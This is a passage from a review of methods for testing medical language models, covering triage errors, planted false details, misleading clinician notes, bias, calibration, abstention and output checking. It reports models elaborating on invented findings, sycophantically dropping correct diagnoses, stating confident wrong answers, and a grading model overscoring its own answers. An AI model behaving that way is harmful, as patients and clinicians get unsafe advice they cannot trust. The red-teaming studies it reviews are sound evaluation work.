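The January product is out of date, as OpenAI says, but an update doesn't necessarily fix a particular failure. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 7 of 150 responses to questions about breathing problems, including 4 of the 50 responses about high-risk cases. Those cases differed from the original vignettes, so the results don't show whether the asthma problem remains. A better test would rerun the original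 vignettes on the current product and give it scripted replies to its questions, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend.

### OpenEvidence on the same vignettes

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, the platform for clinicians, in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. Two of the researchers, Mahmud Omar and Eyal Klang, had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies. Comments from relatives had no detectable effect. It over-triaged 68.0% of the cases that patients could manage at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%.

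OpenEvidence missed emergencies only in vignettes without findings such as laboratory results, where it missed 25% of them. ChatGPT Health had missed slightly more emergencies with such findings than without them, so the added information apparently didn't help it. OpenEvidence also declined to give a level of urgency in 65 responses, all to less urgent messages without such findings. Jia and colleagues counted these separately, which makes sense because a refusal might prompt a physician to order a useful test or might waste time.

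The comparison favours OpenEvidence, but its emergency rate, like the original study's, depends on two patients, and the answer for one of them is disputed. The prompts also use a patient's words, while the platform's users are physicians, who would probably summarise the case differently.

### False details and wrong suggestions

A tester can plant a false detail in a case and see whether the model flags it. In a 2025 study led from Mount Sinai, physicians wrote 300 cases, each containing one made-up detail, such as a blood test that doesn't exist. Six models elaborated on the made-up detail in 66% of answers on average. A prompt warning of inaccurate information reduced the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. Those models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat. For the headache tool, the clinic could add an invented scan result to the patient's history and check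 whether the tool treats it as reassuring. Asking a model about an image it wasn't given tests a similar weakness.

A clinician's wrong suggestion usually sounds reasonable, so it is harder to notice than an invented test. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked for likely diagnoses and next steps, then repeated the request with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed some harmful steps. They instructed the models to do their own analysis and ran every case 20 times.

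With the misleading notes, the share of answers that included the right diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but by 1.7 to 4.4 points for GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings, which let the model work through a problem for longer. Good notes raised that share by an average of 20.4 points, partly because they contained the right diagnosis.

On average, the models also repeated 32.1% of the steps that expert raters judged potentially fatal, but a step counted as repeated if it appeared in even one of the 20 runs. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in each run would appear at least once in 20 runs about 64% of the time. In contrast, 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in more than half of the runs. The 5.3% figure is a better measure of systematic copying, although a step that appears only occasionally could still harm a patient.

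That difference suggests a safeguard, which is to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in most runs. Lopez and colleagues found that this kept 73.1% of the helpful steps that experts had suggested, so the clinician would lose some good advice. Adding a sentence in which the clinician admits to being unsure helped the models recover the right diagnosis, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

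A model can reject bad suggestions by rejecting all suggestions. Lopez and colleagues therefore also had the clinician argue for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong. GPT-4o accepted the correction every time, but it also abandoned a right diagnosis 97.0% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis only 5.6–7.3% of the time, but it accepted only about 27% of correct arguments. A hospital that tested only for harmful agreement would miss GPT-5's tendency to reject correct arguments. Clinicians using a model like GPT-4o would do better to get its diagnosis before giving their own.

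### Race, sex and income

To test for bias, researchers keep the medical facts the same and change the description of the patient. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* did this with nine LLMs and 1,000 emergency department cases. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. The result doesn't show which group received the better advice, since some of the extra scans may have been unnecessary.

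Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles to care on ChatGPT Health's advice, but their test could have missed a sizeable effect. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the data are compatible with a true rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. The prompts mentioned race only when the patient was Black, so the test also can't separate the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning race.

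A newer benchmark, MedGuard, produced much worse results. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that 16 models predicted patients' risk of death or healthcare costs, and that a model counted as fair if its prediction stayed the same when only race, ethnicity or sex changed. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. The standard is strict enough that a model could fail even if it ignored race entirely, because its predictions might vary from run to run. The test therefore needs repeated runs of unchanged cases for comparison.

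The right answer can also depend on who the patient is. For example, sudden abdominal pain in a young woman should prompt a question about pregnancy. So a clinician has to decide in advance which changes to the patient's details should not affect the advice. A clinic testing its headache tool for bias would do best to start with details that clearly shouldn't matter, such as the patient's job or neighbourhood.

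### Unsafe instructions and safety reminders

A model may choose a dangerous action because it was instructed to, even when it can identify the danger. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study led from Mount Sinai that tested for this failure in 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers prepared 601 cases, 501 of them variations on 50 templates and 100 based on hospital records. They combined these with differently worded instructions and asked each model to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Repeated runs brought the total to more than 10 million outputs.

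Without a reminder, the models made a potentially harmful choice 16.6% of the time. Brief reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced this to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. A hospital has good reason to test such a reminder, since it cut these choices by about two-fifths with very little effort, though about one choice in ten was still potentially harmful under these conditions. Safety instructions gave smaller and less consistent improvements in MedGuard, perhaps because it covered a wider range of problems, including privacy and bias.

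The study also shows why testers need repeated runs. The researchers repeated each request ten times, and all ten responses fell into the same category in 80.4% of these groups of ten. Some of the other groups included both safe and potentially harmful choices. If a model makes a harmful choice in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it.

### Critical failures behind good averages

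Even a test full of dangerous cases can hide failures if the tester reports only the average. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested 11 models on 690 scenarios. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The scenarios included missing facts, conflicting details and changes to the patient's background, and each answer received a score from 0 to 1. Here are five of the models:

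| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the best averages but failed at least one scenario completely. A single zero among 690 scores lowers the average by only about 0.001, which is too little to notice. Feier and colleagues argue for giving more weight to the lowest score and the spread of scores. But the lowest score depends on one answer that might be different on the next run. Ranking models by their lowest score would also make GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of these models, look safer than Claude Opus 4.1. A hospital would learn more from a list of every dangerous answer and how often each one recurs.

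The scoring also has weaknesses. GPT-5 made the first assessment of every answer, including its own, and all the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company. Human reviewers checked 760 responses, about 10% of the total, including all those from high-risk scenarios. They found that GPT-5 tended to score sympathetic answers too highly when they left out a necessary safety step. If clinicians can't mark every answer, they should at least mark those from high-risk scenarios.

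### From provoked failures to failures in practice

An error can be more or less common among patients than in a test designed to provoke it. In the headache example, the tool missed 8% of bleeds without a relative's comment and 24% with one (ignoring worries about cost). If 5% of patients with a bleed mention such a comment, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 24%, or 8.8%. If 40% do, it is 14.4%. The clinic can estimate that share from its old messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no equivalent data on how people use ChatGPT Health, so they could not convert their results into a rate for the public.

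A rare trigger can still matter when a product has many users. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If one in 10,000 of them included a particular trigger in a message, that would be more than 4,000 people a day.

Failure-mode tests also find only the failures that someone thought to look for. Nobody working from the clinic's hazard table would think to test whether normal blood results affect a crisis banner. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that problem while studying triage, by looking at everything on the screen. A clinic can set aside time for nurses to use the tool without a script and report anything odd, then turn each report into a new set of paired cases.

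As with benchmarks, developers may tune their models to pass a published failure-mode test. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their vignettes, so a future model could get the asthma case right because it has learned that case, but still underestimate other conditions that worsen over several hours. Testers can check for this by writing new cases about similar conditions, such as a spreading infection, and keeping them private.

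## Measuring stated confidence and deciding when the model should not answer

A failure-mode test can show a clinic that its headache tool does worse when a relative plays down the symptoms, but the nurse still has to work out which of today's suggestions are wrong. A confidence score beside each suggestion would help her if low scores marked the wrong ones. She could check those first, or the clinic could set the tool to abstain, which means declining to answer so that the case goes to a clinician. Before studying whether clinicians use the scores well, someone has to test whether low-scoring suggestions are in fact more likely to be wrong.

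### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to include one in its answer, such as "routine appointment, 90% confident". This works with any model, but the model generates "90%" token by token, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in that process ties the number to how often such answers are right.

Researchers can also measure confidence using the probabilities that the model computes for its next token. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability of each letter at the point where the model answers, rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, and use each result as the confidence in that answer. Free text is harder because a phrase's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning, so the probability of one diagnosis is divided between phrases such as "subarachnoid haemorrhage" and "bleeding around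 the brain". Some companies also hide these probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could obtain them for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. In one test, the small open model Mistral-7B stated an average confidence of 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 65.7%. For GPT-4o, the figures were much closer, at 86.3% and 88.3%.

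The third source is agreement among repeated answers. For free text, the software first has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and a measure called semantic entropy does this. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies it to lists of possible diagnoses. Here is a simpler case with one diagnosis per run. Ten runs on the headache message produce "migraine" four times, "migraine headache" twice, "migrainous headache" once, "subarachnoid haemorrhage" twice and "bleed around the brain" once. The software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which leaves seven answers for migraine and three for a bleed. It then computes the entropy from each group's share of the answers, p:

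H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61

Entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing. If the software didn't group answers by meaning, it would count five different answers here, and the entropy would be 1.47. *Calibrated?* (2026) calculates a confidence score by dividing the entropy by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. For ten answers the largest value is ln 10, or 2.30, so the confidence with grouping is 0.73.

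Three of these ten runs named a bleed, which is more useful to know than that number because it gives the nurse a good reason to phone at once.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies this condition for every level of confidence p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

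The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a tool gives 120 answers at 95% confidence, of which 102 (85%) are right, and 80 answers at 70% confidence, of which 60 (75%) are right. Then:

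ECE = (120/200) × |0.85 − 0.95| + (80/200) × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

Comparing the overall averages would make the tool look better calibrated than it is. Its average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 81%, a gap of 4 points, because overconfidence in one bin partly cancels underconfidence in the other. ECE avoids this cancellation between bins, but it doesn't show that 18 answers were wrong at 95% confidence. The nurse is least likely to check those errors, so a tester should also report how many there were.

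The Brier score penalises confident errors more heavily. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence, c, and its result, y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while one at 70% adds 0.49. The example's score is 0.1585. A tool that gave the same answers but stated 81% confidence for each would score slightly better, at 0.1539, and its ECE would be zero. But its confidence would be useless to the nurse in deciding which answers to check, because it would be the same for every answer.

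### Discrimination

What that tool lacks is discrimination, which is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c right > c wrong) + ½ P(c right = c wrong)

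An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 162 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which make 6,156 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,040 pairs and ties in 3,036. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.58.

Calibration is easier to repair afterwards than discrimination. If the clinic relabels every 95% as 85% and every 70% as 75%, the example's ECE falls to zero, but the answers stay in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.58. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports a real case of this. Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a small model adapted for Arabic, answered 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Mariya divided its raw scores by a constant fitted on questions with known answers, a method called temperature scaling. This cut the ECE from about 0.31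 to 0.04, but nearly all the adjusted confidences were close to 30%, roughly the model's accuracy, and the AUROC was only 0.579.

A model can be poorly calibrated and still tend to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano answered 93.5% of 108 questions correctly with an average confidence of 78.4%. It was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.151, but its AUROC was 0.876. This AUROC is encouraging but imprecise, because the model made only about seven errors.

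Agreement among repeated answers may separate correct from incorrect answers better than the model's stated confidence does. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested both on MedQA with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.585, and the entropy of eight repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.681. Eight runs take about eight times as much computation as one. Neither score is good enough to rely on by itself.

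### Confidence in newer models

Most of these models are small or old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The model made 237 errors, 180 of them at a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. A rule that sent every answer below 0.9 to a clinician would have stopped only the other 57.

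The study's main subject is Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of stating one. Jev made only 48 of its 346 errors at a probability of 0.9 or more, but it also gave fewer right answers with high confidence, so it could not answer more questions at a given accuracy. On the PubMedQA benchmark, every model tested had an error rate of 12% to 14% on the answers it kept at a cut-off of 0.9.

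How well stated confidence matches accuracy differs between companies' models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models on questions outside medicine. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers in the top confidence band, averaging 98.5% confidence, and got 82.9% of them right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers in that band, averaging 94.5% confidence, and got 94.8% right. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was much less reliable in the next band down, where it averaged 86% and the model got 13 of 20 answers right. A hospital that switches models would have to repeat these measurements on the new one.

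### Removing the right answer

A model should also be able to recognise questions it can't answer properly. The most common test is to replace the right option in a multiple-choice question with one that lets the model decline to answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues did this with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, using the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows four of their five models. Confident errors are wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8, as a share of all 500 questions.

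| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Confident errors after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was nearly calibrated on the original questions. When the correct option was removed, it still chose a wrong one about 81% of the time. Good calibration on ordinary questions therefore did not ensure that it would abstain when no option was correct.

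GPT-5's average stated confidence did fall, however, from 81% to 69%, and more than three-quarters of its wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or below. A clinic that withheld every answer at or below that level, whichever option the model chose, would have stopped most of these errors. It would probably have withheld many correct answers too, since GPT-5's average confidence on ordinary questions was barely above 80%.

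The design has a serious weakness because the question still contains enough information to work out the answer after the correct option is deleted. "Insufficient information" is therefore untrue. A model that works out the right answer and can't find it on the list has to choose between a wrong answer and a false statement about the case. People and models also both learn from exam questions to pick the nearest option.

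How often a model abstains depends heavily on how the option to abstain is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the right answers from difficult cases published in JAMA. GPT-5.2 abstained in just over half of them when the alternative was "None of the above", but in only 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Some of the difference may reflect sound reasoning, since "None of the above" is the only one of these options that is plainly true. Still, a tool that rarely chooses to ask for help is a poor fit for a clinic where help is readily available.

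Two other studies suggest that the weakness doesn't explain everything. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, found that leading models rarely abstained even when the question itself was hidden, which left them without enough information to answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, told models to abstain if no option was appropriate, which removes the problem of the untrue statement. GPT-5.4 still chose a wrong option for 64% of the altered MedQA questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 81%.

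Handler and colleagues then added a prompt encouraging the models to abstain when uncertain. The rates fell to 42% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Claude Opus 4.7. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer. The fifth, Grok 3, had the largest drop in its rate, from 75% to 29%, but lost more accuracy. Like the safety reminders in the Mount Sinai study, the prompt helped but left many errors.

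### Removing the facts

Deleting information from the case itself is closer to clinical work. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MedAbstain that does this. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to remove the details that each exam question depended on, and added an option to abstain. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was the right response to 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of those.

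Machcha and colleagues also report that 71.43% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, and conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if 77.55% of the questions call for abstention, a model that abstained at random would be right to abstain 77.55% of the time. The sample may also have been very small, since the reported percentages would all fit 49 questions, with the model abstaining on seven and being right to do so on five. The finding that the model abstained far too rarely is much better supported than any claim about how well it chose when to abstain.

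In a conversation, a model can ask for the missing fact instead of abstaining. Handler and colleagues tested this with 861 questions from HealthBench, some of which lacked information that physicians considered necessary. Depending on the model, these incomplete questions drew premature advice 5% to 36% of the time when they contained signs of danger and 73% to 96% of the time when they sounded harmless. LLMs did the scoring, and some of the advice counted as premature may have been reasonable, such as a list of common causes for a tremor. But a question can sound harmless because the missing fact is the sign of danger, as when the woman with the headache left its sudden onset out of her first message.

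In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They used 50 synthetic cases and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the facts in each, without telling the models how much was missing. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 often chose different actions. When every fact was revealed, Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen asked for more information in half.

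Letting Qwen ask for more facts did not make it more accurate. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones across the 200 versions of the cases. When it could also ask, it made 78 correct and 30 wrong, so the error rate among its diagnoses rose from 23% to 28%. Part of the drop in correct diagnoses came from the test's rules, which ended a case without a diagnosis if Qwen asked for a fact when none were left. This happened in 25 versions. In practice, a nurse would have replied that there was nothing to add. GPT-5.6 Terra also ran with its reasoning turned off, so the study is a poor guide to which model behaves best.

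### Models that read images

Confidence scores seem even less useful for images. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a 5, its diagnosis agreed with the dermatologists' 67% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's agreed 47% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was in between.

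The ratings also hardly changed from one photograph to the next, which is a bigger problem. For all three models, the ratings for the leading diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2, whether the dermatologists had found the case easy or hard. The correlation between the ratings and the dermatologists' confidence was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and below 0.1 for the other two. A clinic that asked dermatologists to review only the low-confidence photographs would be choosing them almost at random.

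Larger models aren't necessarily better calibrated. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images and found all eight overconfident. The smallest model in the Qwen3-VL family was right 56% of the time with 86% confidence. One with 16 times as many parameters was right 65% of the time with 95% confidence, so its confidence still exceeded its accuracy by about 30 points.

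On open-ended questions, recalibration cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy (ECE) from 0.419 to 0.042 for the mid-sized models. It did not change the AUROC, for the reason given above. To improve discrimination, the researchers had to add new information, a measure of whether the answer was grounded in the image, which raised the AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

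Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models to state their confidence more reliably by showing them each question with and without its image. One model, MedGemma, reached an AUROC of 0.926 on the benchmark used for training. A rival method had a much better ECE on the same questions (0.050 against 0.184) but an AUROC of only 0.693, so a buyer who compared only ECE would have picked the less useful method. Clinicians would most want a warning on difficult cases, but on the hardest benchmark, where the models were right about a fifth of the time, every method had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, about the level of chance.

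### Choosing a threshold

A clinic that has a usable confidence score can set a threshold and let the tool answer only when the score is above it. Coverage is the share of cases the tool answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk. For example, on Mariya's English questions, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 43.9% when it answered all of them, but on 9.8% when it answered only the 20% it was most confident about.

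To choose a threshold, the clinic needs calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that nobody used to build the tool. Imagine that it has 400 past messages and wants a selective risk below 5%:

| Answer only at or above | Answered | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 400 | 100% | 40 | 10.0% | Above 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 75% | 14 | 4.7% | 0.46 |
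| 0.80 | 250 | 63% | 8 | 3.2% | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 50% | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 25% | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 |

At a threshold of 0.70 the observed risk is already below 5%, but the true risk could easily be higher. The last column comes from an exact binomial test. It gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly at the limit:

p = P(Bin(n, 0.05) ≤ number of errors)

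Here Bin(n, 0.05) is the number of errors in n independent answers when each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If p is below 0.05, the clinic can reject a risk of 5% or more. With 200 answered cases, it can do so with at most four errors (p = 0.026), because five give p = 0.062. The 3/n rule used earlier is the special case with no errors.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a closely related method that computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. The exact bound is about 4.5% for four errors in 200 and 5.2% for five, so the decision is the same.

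As with the sample sizes discussed earlier, a good tool can fail by chance. A tool with a true error rate of 2% has a 37% chance of making five or more errors in 200 answers.

Each additional threshold tested is another chance to pass by luck. One correction is to divide the 0.05 among the thresholds. With five thresholds, each would need a p-value below 0.01, which allows at most three errors in 200 answers, and no row of the table would pass. A less demanding method is to fix the order in advance, start with the strictest threshold and stop at the first failure, which lets each test use the full 0.05. In the table, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.80 fails, so the clinic can use 0.90.

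The nurse then has to handle half of the messages, or 2,500 of the 5,000 a year, without a suggestion. If these are the harder half, as they should be, the tool may save her less time than 50% coverage implies. The clinic would also have to make sure that she doesn't take a missing suggestion to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The tester chooses an error level, such as 10%, and the method builds sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are.

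For each of 99 calibration cases, the tester subtracts the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. The tester then sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. (For m cases, the position is (m + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.) If the 90th result is 0.85, the set for each new patient includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If the headache tool assigns a probability of 0.80 to "routine appointment", 0.12 to "appointment today" and 0.08 to "emergency department", the set contains only "routine appointment". If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the set contains all three options, and it is sensible for the tool to abstain.

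Mariya tested this in 24 settings, and the share of sets containing the right answer was always within 0.6 percentage points of the target. But a weak model meets the target by including most of the options, and a set with every option always contains the right answer but doesn't narrow the choice. At the 90% level, Qwen2.5-7B's sets on English questions contained 63% of the options on average, and Jais's sets on Arabic questions contained 89%.

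The 90% is also an average over all sets, so small sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time. About a quarter of Qwen's sets on the English questions contained every option and so could not be wrong. The error rate among the rest was about 13%. A clinic that wants to limit errors among the answers it acts on should test the error rate of those answers directly, as in the table above.

### When every repeated answer is wrong

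Wang and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same wrong answer every time, an error that can't be detected by checking whether its answers agree. In their system, Qwen3-8B answers each question eight times. If all eight answers match, the system stops. Otherwise, it looks up medical documents and tries again. On MedQA, all eight answers matched in the first round for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

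Eight runs of one model share the same training, whereas eight doctors who agree may have trained in different places and noticed different things. If the model learned something false in training, all eight runs will repeat it. A larger model would probably make fewer such errors, but Wang and colleagues tested only models of about this size.

Their method for catching these errors, ProbeGuard, uses two further signals. First, it checks whether the eight explanations support one another, since answers based on a shared mistake may have different justifications. Second, it searches for evidence against the answer and asks the model to answer again. Across three benchmarks, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers after this challenge, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

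In a version of the challenge with neutral instructions, the model changed 12.0% of its wrong answers on MedQA and 3.6% of its right ones. Most of the changed answers had still been right, about 23 compared with 12 wrong ones, because the model had answered 646 questions correctly. Together the two signals reached an AUROC of 0.685 on these unanimous answers, and adding token probabilities raised it to 0.730.

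ProbeGuard then sets a threshold with the exact binomial test. With an error limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Answering every unanimous question would also have met this limit, with an error rate of 13.4%. With more calibration questions, the researchers could certify a limit of 10%, but the system then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions. Of those answers, 6.5% were wrong, which is still above the 5% limit in the clinic's example.

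These results come from multiple-choice exams, but they show hospitals that a statistical guarantee can still hold when the score is mediocre, although the tool then answers fewer questions.

### When the patients differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. If they don't, the guarantees no longer apply to the clinic's patients. Wang and colleagues found that 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA and 79.0% were wrong on MedXpertQA, so a threshold fitted to MedQA would offer no protection on MedXpertQA. When they pooled MedQA with another benchmark, they could not certify any threshold.

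A model's confidence score may not fall when a patient is unlike any in its training data. Maximin Lange of King's College London told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) about a model that gave confident recommendations for such patients, with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case.

The clinic's population could change because a new housing estate brings younger patients or the website starts asking for shorter messages. Updating the underlying LLM has the same effect even with the same patients, because the old scores no longer describe the new model. The clinic would then need new calibration cases. If the original calibration cases were tidy past cases chosen for convenience, they would not match the clinic's population from the start.

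### When the average hides a group

A tool can meet a guarantee on its overall error rate and still have a much higher error rate for some patients. Suppose 90% of the messages it answers come from patients who write fluent English, and it gets 2% of those wrong. The other 10% come from less fluent patients, and it gets 25% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25%, or 4.3%, which is within the tool's 5% limit even though one in four answers to the second group is wrong.

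Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of confidence scores depends on the medical specialty and the type of question. *Calibrated?* reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion can distort both a model's accuracy and its confidence.

The remedy is to run the binomial test separately for each group that matters, which takes many more cases. Even with no errors, a group needs 59 answered cases to show a risk below 5%. If only 20 of the clinic's 200 answered cases come from less fluent patients, getting all 20 right gives a p of 0.36, which is weak evidence that the risk for that group is below 5%. The clinic could collect more cases from these patients, or have the tool abstain on their messages until the clinic has enough.

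Patients with a bleed matter most here, but only about two of the 200 answered messages would come from them. The tool could tell both to book a routine appointment, make up to two other errors, and still pass. So the clinic needs its separate test on past bleed cases.

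## Checking outputs against sources, patient records and other models

With a confidence score, the nurse can see that an answer may be wrong, but not which statement to doubt. Automated output checking compares each part of the answer with the patient's record, a guideline or a research paper to find the faulty statement.

### Checking a note claim by claim

Suppose the headache tool also drafts a short note for the nurse:

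> She has had a headache since yesterday, which came on gradually. She has a history of migraine and takes no regular medicines. Ibuprofen gave some relief. A routine appointment is suitable.

The software first splits the note into single claims, because a sentence can be partly right. For each claim, it searches the record for the passages most likely to be relevant. An LLM then compares the claim with those passages and labels it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed". The instructions forbid the LLM from using outside medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the reference doesn't mention counts as "not addressed". A claim that states as fact something the reference gives only as a possibility counts as "contradicted".

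Under those rules, the labels for the note would be:

| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The headache began yesterday | Today's message: "headache since yesterday" | Supported |
| It came on gradually | Nothing about the onset | Not addressed |
| She has a history of migraine | 2019 note: "possible migraine, review if it recurs" | Contradicted |
| She takes no regular medicines | Medication list: sertraline, daily | Contradicted |
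| Ibuprofen gave some relief | Today's message: "ibuprofen took the edge off" | Supported |
| A routine appointment is suitable | Nothing | Not addressed |

The software flags four claims. Three are statements about the patient, which the nurse can correct. The fourth is advice, and its label doesn't show whether the advice is safe.

Now suppose the record also contains a 2022 entry that the woman's mother had a ruptured brain aneurysm, which makes a bleed more likely. The note leaves this out, and claim-by-claim checking can't detect the omission because there is no claim to check. To find it, the software has to start from the record, list the facts there, decide which ones matter for a headache, and look for those in the note. Deciding which ones matter is the hard part, since a long record can contain thousands of facts. Neither method finds a fact that is missing from both the note and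 the record. If the draft had not mentioned the onset, nothing would have prompted the nurse to ask about it.

### Checking text against health records

VeriFact, a system from Stanford, checks claims against patients' records. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested it on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. The same model split the summaries into claims and labelled each one after reading up to 50 facts from the patient's record. One summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. VeriFact flagged this because the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason.

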